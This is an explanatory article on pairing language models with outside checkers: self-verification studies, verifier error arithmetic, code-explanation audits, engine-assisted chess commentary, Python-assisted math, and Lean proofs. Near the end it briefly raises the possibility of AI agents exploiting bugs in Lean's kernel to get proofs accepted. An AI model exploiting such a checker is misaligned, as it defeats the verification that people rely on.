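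Self-checking lowered the score in three domains and raised it in Blocksworld. In graph coloring, the score fell mainly because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, then moved on to worse ones. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, but a program that rejected every coloring would have been right 76% of the time.

In the last two columns, the model received no feedback, and the system repeated the same question until the verifier accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain, and Stechly and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from many guesses and a sound verifier. Blocksworld is an exception, because naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Detailed feedback is therefore worth trying before giving it up.

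### What reasoning models have changed

The models in those two studies predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often check their work along the way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

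Lu and colleagues then had models accept or reject solutions, and measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain was close to zero when a model judged its own work, and largest when it judged the work of a model from a different family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model has already done most of the checking it can do by the time it answers, so checking again adds little.

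A model that writes "let me check" has not necessarily checked anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses in which most such checks had little effect on the final answer. In their own experiment, they trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve math problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were right. They then tested how well the models judged another model's solutions.

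Training the smallest model to solve problems left its accuracy at judging solutions almost unchanged, at 46%, while training it to judge raised this to 62%. Models trained only to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. But for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, both kinds of training improved judging by similar amounts, 4.4 points for training to solve and 5.0 for training to judge. Training can evidently improve self-checking, but this training relied on an outside verifier, a program that compared each solution with a reference answer.

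The claim that self-review makes GPT-4's answers worse therefore shouldn't be applied to reasoning models. The better argument for an outside program is now that a model tends to miss its own errors, and there is no reason to expect the same errors from a program that computes the answer by a different method. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may be better at checking their own work.

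### How a small error rate in the verifier adds up

An outside verifier can also be wrong. Suppose that a share p of the model's proposals is right, and that the verifier accepts all of these and also a share f of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

Suppose a verifier accepts every right proposal and a fraction f = 0.05 of the wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 proposals are right, it accepts those 200 and 40 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. On a harder task, where only 20 of the 1,000 are right, the same verifier accepts those 20 and 49 wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers are right. To reach 95% on the harder task, f would have to be about 0.001.

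More attempts don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right, because each attempt has the same chance of producing a right answer and the same chance of producing a wrong one that passes. With p = 0.02 and f = 0.05, the loop accepts an answer within ten attempts in 51% of runs. The answer is right in 15% of all runs and wrong in 36%. With 50 attempts, it is right in 28% and wrong in 69%, so the extra attempts mostly turn "no answer found" into a wrong answer. Only a sound verifier, such as a proof checker working as intended, avoids this, because its f is zero.

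If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, rejecting right ones lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. When it accepts only a share c of the right answers, c·p replaces p in both places where p stands alone in the formula, while (1 − p) stays the same. The AWS policy checker accepted 14.9% of right answers and 1.8% of wrong ones. About two thirds of the answers in that test were right, so 94% of those it accepted were right. If only one in 50 had been right, about 15% of the accepted answers would have been right.

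Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested the effect of repeated attempts at programming problems. They used the HumanEval benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which programs were really correct. In one problem, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded each number down to a whole number, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

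For several weaker models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The formula predicts this ceiling. But it also predicts that accepted answers are equally reliable at every attempt, whereas Stroebl and colleagues found that answers accepted on later attempts were less reliable.

Programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right because problems differ in difficulty. The researchers describe Llama 3.1 8B with a simple model in which 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard. Llama solves an easy problem 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. Most easy problems get an accepted program on the first attempt, so 83% of the problems that go to a second attempt are hard. The share of accepted programs that are right falls from 84% on the first attempt to 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

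These figures also show when to stop. A third attempt produces a right program 15% of the time and a wrong one that passes 21% of the time, so it is worth making only if the harm from a wrong program is less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a right one. If the harm is twice the benefit, the system should stop after one attempt, and if it is ten times the benefit, the system shouldn't use the model for this at all. In the experiment itself, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even if computing was free. The Code Llama models' reliability fell more slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm.

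Before building the loop, a designer can estimate p and f from a few hundred proposals with known answers. Separate estimates for easy and hard questions are best, since an average over both would hide the problem.

### Auditing the finished text

In an audit, the model writes freely and a program then checks the result. The AWS service checks answers about a policy this way, and *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) does the same for explanations of code.

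In one of their tasks, a program has used a piece of memory before storing a value there. An agent, here a language model that can search and read the source files, explains how this happened. The audit then has three parts:

1. A language model converts the explanation into formal facts with a fixed vocabulary, such as "`data_` is uninitialized at line 375 of this file" or "the value at this line flows to that line".
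2. The researchers have stated in advance what an explanation must establish: that a value is uninitialized at one place, that it flows to another, and that the program uses it there.
3. Soufflé, a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules, determines whether the facts meet this condition.

For the explanation to be correct, the code must imply the agent's claims, and the claims must imply the condition. Sistla and colleagues check only the second implication. If the agent invents a data flow that completes the chain, Soufflé accepts it. The audit can therefore find a missing step but not a false one. They leave the comparison of claims with the code to future work.

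The agent ran five times on each of 20 bugs, and a person judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The audit confirmed only 18 of these 88, mostly because the conversion left out facts that the explanation had stated. Repeating the conversion five times and pooling the facts raised this to 36, and at least one explanation passed for 13 of the 20 bugs. With a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the audit confirmed 27 after a single conversion.

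None of the 12 invalid explanations passed, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. Pooling is also risky because each conversion gives the model another chance to invent a fact that completes the chain, and nothing checks that fact against the code.

The second task was to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The formal facts describe the code that the agent has retrieved, and Soufflé compares the two descriptions. In one pair, the first version of a loop checks that a position lies within a text before reading the character there. The second version reads first and checks afterwards, so it can read memory outside the text. The agent declared the two versions equivalent, but the formal facts recorded the different order, and Soufflé reported that the versions were not equivalent.

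The agent was wrong on 8 of 20 pairs, and the audit caught six of these errors. In all six, the agent had called different programs equivalent. A checker that always returned "not equivalent" would have caught them too, but it would also have rejected the three equivalent pairs that the audit correctly confirmed. The audit rejected three other correct answers because its vocabulary couldn't express why the programs matched, for instance when one used a `switch` statement and the other a chain of `if` statements. The researchers chose 15 of the 20 pairs to suit their analysis, so a random sample would probably give worse results.

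The audit missed two errors, both cases where the agent had wrongly called equivalent programs different. In one, the programs differed only in a call to a function named `value`, which the agent had never looked up. The audit worked from the code that the agent had retrieved, so it lacked the same information and reached the same wrong answer.

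## Explaining chess moves with an engine's help

When Sistla and colleagues audited explanations of code, their check missed whatever the agent had failed to retrieve. Chess mostly avoids this problem, because one line of text can record where every piece stands and whose turn it is. A short program that implements the rules can use that line to list every legal move and every attacked square exactly.

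An engine can only estimate how good a move is in most positions, but it does so far better than people. Stockfish, for example, returns the best line of play it has found and a score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Software can convert a score of c centipawns into an estimated chance of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

Losing a pawn's worth of advantage lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to 41% in a level position, but by only one percentage point when the player is ten pawns ahead.

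The rules program and the engine supply facts and estimates, but a club player who reads "−1.3" learns only that Black is better. The language model has to explain why.

### From the position to a paragraph

A coaching program can do most of its work before the model writes anything. Hebbar and colleagues give a position that shows how. White's king is on h1, with a bishop next to it on g2, and White's queen stands undefended on e7. Black has a rook on g5 and moves the queen from f4 to h4, giving check. A pipeline could handle the move like this:

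1. The rules program finds that White has only two legal replies: moving the king to g1, or blocking the check by moving the bishop to h3.
2. The engine examines both. If the bishop blocks, Black's queen captures it and gives checkmate. If the king moves, Black's rook takes the bishop on g2 with check, and Black's queen can then take White's queen.
3. Small functions look for motifs, the named patterns that players learn. The rook stood between the two queens, so moving it uncovers an attack, which players call a discovered attack.
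4. Software stores the results in labeled fields: the two replies, the line that follows each, the motif, and the score before and after the move.
5. The model turns these fields into prose: the check forces the king to g1, and the rook then captures on g2 to open the diagonal to White's queen.

The designer must decide how many lines to pass on. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, follow the engine's best move on the player's turns but keep up to three strong replies on the opponent's. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so following every reply over two opponent turns would produce about 1,200 lines, while keeping three at each turn produces nine.

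Cui and colleagues then tested whether the resulting prose helped readers play. In the automatic test, two language models, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, played 100 chess puzzles with and without a description. On each of the opponent's turns, the test tried several replies and continued with the one the model handled worst, so a description that covered only the main line would lose points.

Descriptions based on engine lines improved play, but giving the reader the lines themselves usually helped more, because the descriptions left out some of the opponent's options. Naming only the relevant concepts, such as "fork", usually helped little. A coach should therefore show the engine's line beside the written explanation, on a board where the player can step through it.

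### Finding the motif that matters

A program can reliably detect a discovered attack, but one position may contain dozens of patterns, and most have nothing to do with why the move is good. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested how well language models pick the relevant one. They used 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and another move lost it. Stockfish played on from both moves, and the models saw four of the resulting boards for each. The models had to write a motif as a Python function that returned True for the boards that followed the best move and False for those that followed the other.

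The researchers then ran each function on 24 new boards. Eight were good, eight came from the weaker move, and eight began with the good move but included a later error that lost the advantage. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy on the three groups. One function checked whether Black had a pawn on d6. It separated the first two groups but also returned true after the later errors, so it did little to explain why Black stood better.

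Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when it wrote motifs directly from the boards. Press and Golubev then had it propose general motifs over 100 rounds, while a program tested each on 200,000 positions. The program kept a motif f if it was true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. For example, "ahead in material" held in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, a gap Δ(f) of 56 points. To explain a particular move, the program ranked the stored motifs by

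Δ(f) · fit(f)

where fit(f) measures how well the motif separates the good and bad boards for that move. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, and the method improved all eight models in the study.

The scores are still low. A function that returned True or False at random would average about 35%, because it would get roughly half of each group right. Real motifs can do worse, since they often give the same answer for a whole group of similar boards. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and chose the tested motifs 59.9% of the time, but the confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference may be due to chance. Testing motifs against many positions is better than letting the model improvise them, but the tested motifs aren't yet reliable enough for a coaching program to use them to name the point of a move.

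*Why a chess coach shouldn’t be allowed to invent the position*, a blog post by the developer of a game-review tool, shows the same difficulty in a product. Its sample review gives concrete lines that a reader can check on the board, but it also recommends a move because it "keeps your pieces actively coordinated", a claim that no simple query can settle. The developer admits that quiet positions, which have no immediate tactics, can be hard to explain.

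### Earlier commentary systems

The 2022 system by Lee, Wu and colleagues gave its language model an engine's verdict on a move, such as "blunder", but not the reasons for it. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tried to supply those reasons. They trained simple classifiers to recognize concepts such as king safety in the internal activations of a neural chess engine. Their system compared each concept's score before and after the move, then gave GPT-4o the concepts whose scores had changed most.

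Five club players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's comments scored 0.36 for correctness when it worked alone, 0.43 when it was given an engine's evaluation, and 0.60 when the concepts were added. Comments written by people on a chess forum scored 0.62. The version with concepts also received a list of every attack on the opponent's pieces, which may account for some of the improvement.

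Mentions of illegal moves or pieces that weren't on the board fell from 46% with GPT-4o alone to 20% with the full system. Wrong judgements of the move or position stayed at around a third, because GPT-4o had the engine's evaluation but often failed to use it correctly.

Kim and colleagues also proposed an automatic way to grade commentary, in which a language model with access to an engine's analysis scores it out of five. Hebbar and colleagues later applied this method to 1,948 comments. In 451 of them, at least half the checkable statements were wrong, yet the grader scored a third of those 451 at four or higher for relevance. It scored incorrect comments by GPT-5.4 about as highly as that model's other comments. If a grader responds mainly to fluency, designers can't use its scores to judge whether adding an engine has helped.

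### Checking commentary claim by claim

Hebbar and colleagues built ACT-Eval to measure correctness separately from fluency. It contains 325 pairs of a position and a move. Seventy-five come from a classic textbook and 50 from notes on elite tournament games in 2026. The other 200 come from 100 positions, each paired once with the engine's best move and once with an error that a strong club player is likely to make.

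Six models explained each move to an imagined club player. Four of them did so both with and without a set of more than 15 chess tools, which can:

- look up pieces, material and legal moves;
- list what a piece attacks and what defends it;
- find open files and pieces on the same line;
- play out a sequence of moves;
- ask Stockfish for the best moves or compare two moves.

GPT-5.4 then served as the judge. It split each comment into atomic claims, and each claim into sub-claims that tools could check. For example, one claim says that Qe4 moves the queen to the center, attacks the bishop on b4, and prepares the queen's entry along the e-file. The tools confirm that the queen moved from b1 to e4, but she does not attack the bishop, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. A claim counts as wrong if any of its sub-claims fails, so this one is wrong.

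For the 125 textbook and tournament positions, which have notes by human experts, the judge also checked how many of the ideas in those notes each comment mentioned.

The last measure is whether a comment recognizes a bad move, meaning one that lowers the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Moves that cost 10 points or less count as sound, and the test leaves out those in between. Since 224 of the 265 remaining moves are sound, a comment that never criticized anything would be right 84.5% of the time. ACT-Eval therefore uses the F1 score, which here is

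F1 = 2 × bad moves correctly flagged / (moves flagged + moves that are bad)

| Model | Tools | Wrong sub-claims (%) | Fully correct claims (%) | Expert ideas covered (%) | Bad-move F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 22.0 | 53.9 | 44.6 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 9.2 | 59.4 | 44.0 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 20.8 | 55.3 | 45.3 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 13.4 | 56.4 | 58.3 | 93.0 |
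| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 10.0 | 74.2 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 6.7 | 52.0 | 48.2 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 36.7 | 40.5 | 30.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 14.6 | 54.8 | 53.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 44.1 | 24.7 | 16.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 55.5 | 22.0 | 13.9 | 27.6 |

Tools reduced the share of wrong sub-claims for all four models, and more than halved it for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But about two in five of GPT-5.4's checkable claims still contained something the judge didn't confirm.

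The largest change was in recognizing bad moves. Without tools, GPT-5.4 flagged 39 moves, but only five of them were among the 41 bad ones. Flagging 39 moves at random would have caught about six. With tools, it flagged 43 moves, including all 41 bad ones. Because the labels came from Stockfish and the model could query Stockfish, this shows that GPT-5.4 made the right query and reported the result faithfully, which is what a coaching program needs. It doesn't show that the model became better at judging chess.

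With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro had fewer wrong sub-claims but also fewer fully correct claims. This is because it used all ten rounds on tool calls and wrote nothing for 29.8% of positions, and ACT-Eval gives an empty comment zero for correct claims and for coverage. In the comments Gemini did write, about 74% of claims were fully correct, the same as without tools, and coverage was 60.3%. All 19 bad moves it missed were in positions where it wrote nothing. Reserving the last round for writing would probably fix most of this. DeepSeek V4 Pro also used up its rounds without writing a comment on 4.0% of positions.

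### What the tools leave to the model

With tools, the models rarely put a piece on the wrong square or suggested an illegal move. Most of their remaining errors were tactical. They misjudged whether an idea worked, overlooked a defense, or called a sequence forced when the opponent had another option. An engine can settle many of these questions, but only if the model uses it to check the right line. For example, a model that claims a knight sacrifice wins may never check the reply that refutes it.

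Choosing what to explain is even harder, and no configuration covered as much as 60% of the experts' ideas. GPT-5.4 covered about 44% with or without tools. Tools raised Claude Opus 4.7's coverage from 45.3% to 58.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 30.1% to 53.2%, so some models do use the extra facts to write better explanations.

The discovered attack from the pipeline example illustrates low coverage. One comment on the queen's check at h4 called it the strongest move, correctly noted that blocking with the bishop allows checkmate, and said that Black keeps a huge attack after the king moves to g1. Each claim was defensible, but the comment omitted the rook capture that wins White's queen, so a student would learn that the check was the right move without learning why.

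Different models miss different ideas. Picking the configuration with the best coverage for each position would raise average coverage to 83.1%. A working system can't do this because the choice requires the experts' notes, but the result suggests merging several drafts might help. Each idea would still need checking, and a comment that listed all of them could make the important one hard to notice.

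Coverage measures only overlap with one expert source for each position, so a comment that explains a different but sound plan gets no credit for it. ACT-Eval also does not test whether players learn anything from the comments.

### How far to trust ACT-Eval's judge

The judge can misread an exact answer from a tool. Hebbar and colleagues give the example of a claim that White cannot prevent a knight from reaching b4. The judge found that the knight move remained legal after several White replies, which supported the claim, but it marked the claim wrong.

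Four experienced players reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts. Depending on the player, they agreed with 83–94% of its rejections but only 14–57% of its approvals. The judge is therefore fairly reliable when it rejects a claim, but not when it approves one. The range for approvals is a rough estimate because only 15 of the 50 verdicts were approvals.

The researchers also collected 29 claims that all four players had confidently marked as wrong. With the same model as judge, about 6 of these errors (21%) were missed with tools and about 14 (48%) without them. But every player had caught these errors, and the judge may well miss a larger share of subtler ones.

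The percentages in the table are estimates that depend on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 12.8% of GPT-5.4's sub-claims with tools to be wrong, while GPT-5.4, judging the same comments, put the figure at 9.5%. Both judges ranked the three models they compared in the same order, with Gemini first. The judge was also stricter than people about coverage. On a sample of 25 comments, it credited 33% of the experts' ideas, while two players credited 41% and 47%. The large differences between results with and without tools are more reliable than the exact percentages.

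### How well models play without help

If models played chess well enough on their own, a coaching program might not need the engine. Their playing strength has risen quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one model, o3, rated above the average chess.com player. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested newer models in 32 games each against engines of known strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an estimated rating of 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. The two studies' ratings aren't directly comparable because they use different scales. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 2201 would score about 5% against the median grandmaster.

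A rating averages over whole games, but a coach has to be right about the position the student is looking at. Bhaskar and colleagues also asked the models for the best move and the line that should follow in 1,000 ordinary positions, and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected score by at least 10 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move was sound in 89.0% of positions, but its whole line was free of mistakes in only 63.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 86.8% and 61.5%. Explanations usually rely on such lines, so more than a third of them would contain a mistake.

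Models are also less dependable in unfamiliar positions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament among 11 models available in February 2026, with 40 games for each pair. The models had no tools and no list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. Gemini 3 Pro finished first and needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. In games with many retries, only 10–20% of the retries occurred in the first half, where the models could rely on memorized openings.

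Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested the role of familiarity by comparing models' moves in well-known opening positions, positions reached by random moves, and positions with the pieces placed at random. The models made illegal moves much more often as the positions grew less familiar, although the rules were the same in all of them. A rules program handles unfamiliar positions as easily as familiar ones. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were mostly tested with little reasoning, so the results may not hold for models given time to think.

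Time to think may also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played at a rating of 2201 when it could reason at length, caught only nine of the 41 bad moves in ACT-Eval without tools. ACT-Eval limited it to 2,048 tokens per comment, and many of the bad moves were ones that tempt strong club players. ACT-Eval probably understates what current models can notice unaided when they have more room to reason.

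A strong language model can now suggest sensible chess moves by itself, and a casual comment may not need a tool call. But running Stockfish every time has little downside. A position and a move are already in a form that the engine can read, so chess needs hardly any of the translation that causes trouble in tax or law. Running the engine also avoids the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro would recommend in 11% of ordinary positions.

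Better play also doesn't guarantee better explanation. Bhaskar and colleagues' small chess-trained model reached a rating of 2697, well above GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, against 3.61 for Sol. Sol was the judge and may have favored its own style, though it also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro above the chess-trained model, at 3.30.

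## Mathematics with calculators, code and proof checkers

A program can sometimes settle a mathematical question completely, even when the claim covers infinitely many numbers, whereas a chess engine can only estimate whether a move is good in most positions. Programs can compute a number, explore many cases, or certify a proof, and these uses support claims of very different strength.

Suppose a reader asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. A calculator shows that n = 7 gives 97, which is prime, but this establishes the claim only for n = 7.

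A short loop can test n² + n + 41 for many values of n. It finds a prime for every n from 0 to 39, and a model that stopped there would have 40 confirmations of a false rule. At n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and by n = 99 the loop has found 14 failures. A single failure is enough to prove that the formula doesn't always give a prime. The loop can't settle whether the formula fails infinitely often, because it only tests finitely many cases.

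That claim needs a proof. If n is a positive multiple of 41, then 41 divides n², n and 41, so it divides n² + n + 41. This sum is larger than 41, so it isn't prime. There are infinitely many multiples of 41, so the formula fails infinitely often. A proof checker can certify every step of this argument.

### What a code interpreter adds

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that a Python interpreter extends what a model can solve. Their first argument uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and repeats that string whenever the same input comes back. If a solution needs the oracle's output, a model with access looks it up and a model without access has to guess. Therefore

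q = p · 2^(−m)

where p is the probability that the model writes the solution with the oracle, and q is the probability that the same model writes it without. If p is one half and m is 20, q is about one in two million.

The proof is valid but has little bearing on Python. A random oracle holds information that the model lacks, whereas an interpreter runs algorithms that the model could in principle carry out in words. Lin and Xu address interpreters in their second argument by counting tokens. A loop that tests ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code, while working through the same tests in words takes many millions. Under any fixed limit on length, some algorithms will fit only if they are written as code.

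This argument only compares two ways of writing the same algorithm, so it does not rule out that a model without code could find a shorter method. For example, testing multiples of 41 one by one would never end, but the proof above takes a few sentences.

Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much an interpreter helps on real problems. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to solve competition problems with Python, and compared it with the ordinary Qwen3-8B working in text. They tested both on AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and on 512 of the hardest problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the model reached the right final answer in at least one attempt.

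| Test | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

With 256 attempts, the Python model solved 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems that the text model never solved, and failed on 1.8% that the text model did solve. On AIME, the gap at 256 attempts was only two problems in 2024 and three in 2025.

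The extra training, which only the Python model had in this comparison, probably explains part of the gap on the first attempt. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which such training improved first attempts but didn't help, and sometimes hurt, when a text-only model had hundreds of attempts. The gap at 256 attempts is therefore better evidence that the interpreter itself helps.

Python also helped on problems that didn't need heavy computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how far a standard algorithm would solve each Omni-MATH problem. On the most abstract ones, the model with Python still led by about nine points with 256 attempts. In some responses, that model tried special cases in code and then looked for a proof of the pattern it had found.

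Lin and Xu changed the training so that the model first called the interpreter after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. Calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same.

### When numerical checks replace the proof

All these scores measure only whether the final answer is right, and a right answer can come from a weak argument. One of Lin and Xu's examples concerns polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ and every corner lies on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the possible pairs (m, n) with m and n each at most 100. The model correctly reduced this to an equation in one unknown. A Python program then checked, for each of the 10,000 pairs, whether the equation's two sides swapped order between fixed test points. The program returned 940, and the model gave that as its answer.

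A swap shows that a solution exists, but there can also be a solution without a swap, because the two sides could cross twice between the test points. The answer of 940 is still correct, since the polygon exists exactly when one of the two numbers is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. The printed response goes straight from the program's output to the answer without explaining this rule.

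Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this habit "tool-induced myopia". To measure it, they collected 1,679 competition problems for which, in the view of a language-model judge, Python is useful but not sufficient. Seven commercial models attempted 1,000 of these problems with and without an interpreter. Besides the share of right answers, the study used three measures of reasoning:

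- the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks;
- how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the reasoning of one version to that of the other;
- a score from a model trained to grade individual steps.

The table shows each result without the interpreter, then with it.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Missing steps (%) | Reasoning preferred (%) | Step score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
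| Average of seven | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 52.4 → 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 54.4 → 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 56.0 → 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |

The average effect on reasoning is modest, and for the two models whose accuracy rose most, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the judge preferred the reasoning produced with the interpreter. The other two measures have weaknesses. One looks for the steps of a reference solution, and a valid solution that takes a different route will lack some of them. The other, a step grader, scored GPT-4.1 far above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 solved almost three times as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such graders perform poorly on long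 chains of reasoning.

With the interpreter, models made fewer mistakes in arithmetic and algebra but more unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions. ReAct's errors shifted similarly when it gained a search tool.

The researchers also read 70 solutions that had right answers but looked most suspect on their measures, and found myopia in 54.3% of them. The rate among all solutions with right answers is probably much lower. Reasoning tended to get worse as the number of tool calls rose, but this may be because harder problems prompt more calls.

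Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the new solutions to the ordinary tool-assisted ones only 52.7% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Further training on pairs of good and bad solutions worked better. The judge preferred the resulting solutions 58.2% of the time, and 27.6% of answers were correct.

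The two studies don't conflict, because one counts right answers and the other examines how models justify them. The interpreter usually helps when the reader only wants a number. If the reader asks whether a rule always holds, a numerical check supports only "true for every n up to 10,000", and the answer should state that limit. Using code well also doesn't mean reasoning less. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models more often verified intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backward from the goal. Models can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct result.

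### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code was correct. Mathematicians now use it with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has verified.

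In Lean, the claim that n² + n + 41 fails to be prime infinitely often looks like this:

```
theorem fails_forever (N : ℕ) :
  ∃ n, n > N ∧ ¬ Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)
```

In words: for every whole number N, there is an n larger than N for which n² + n + 41 isn't prime. The check then runs as follows:

1. A person or a model writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands. Here they would include "take n = 41(N + 1)" and "simplify the algebra".
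2. Lean expands the commands into a proof term, a complete record of the logical steps. This one shows that the formula's value equals 41 × (41(N + 1)² + (N + 1) + 1) and that both factors are larger than 1.
3. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks whether the term proves exactly that statement, and accepts or rejects it.

Lean's kernel checks the finished proof term, so nobody has to trust the commands or the model that wrote them. This makes Lean well suited to generate-and-test, but a rejection gives little information, because a proof with the right idea can fail over a single missing step.

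Writing proofs in this much detail used to take teams of volunteers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can now verify their own papers with AI, and links to instructions for anyone who subscribes to a frontier model.

### What a certificate leaves to trust

Accepting a Lean proof means trusting the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement.

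The kernel can contain bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. The usual precaution is to export the proof and run it through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built `con-leche`, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false proof.

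The axioms are the assumptions from which everything else follows. Lean's standard mathematics uses three, but an author can add more, or leave a gap by writing `sorry`, which makes Lean treat the missing step as an assumption. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so both are easy to detect.

Definitions take more care. `Nat.Prime` comes from Mathlib, where many people have used and examined it. If the author had instead defined a prime as a number above 1 whose only divisor is 1, the theorem would be trivially true, because no such number exists. When a definition is in a shared library, it also affects the work that builds on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

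The most important thing to check is whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a model translating the claim about n² + n + 41 leaves out the condition n > N:

```
theorem fails_forever (N : ℕ) :
  ∃ n, ¬ Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)
```

Now n = 40 works for every N. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem establishes only one failure, not infinitely many. The name `fails_forever` has no effect on what the kernel checks.

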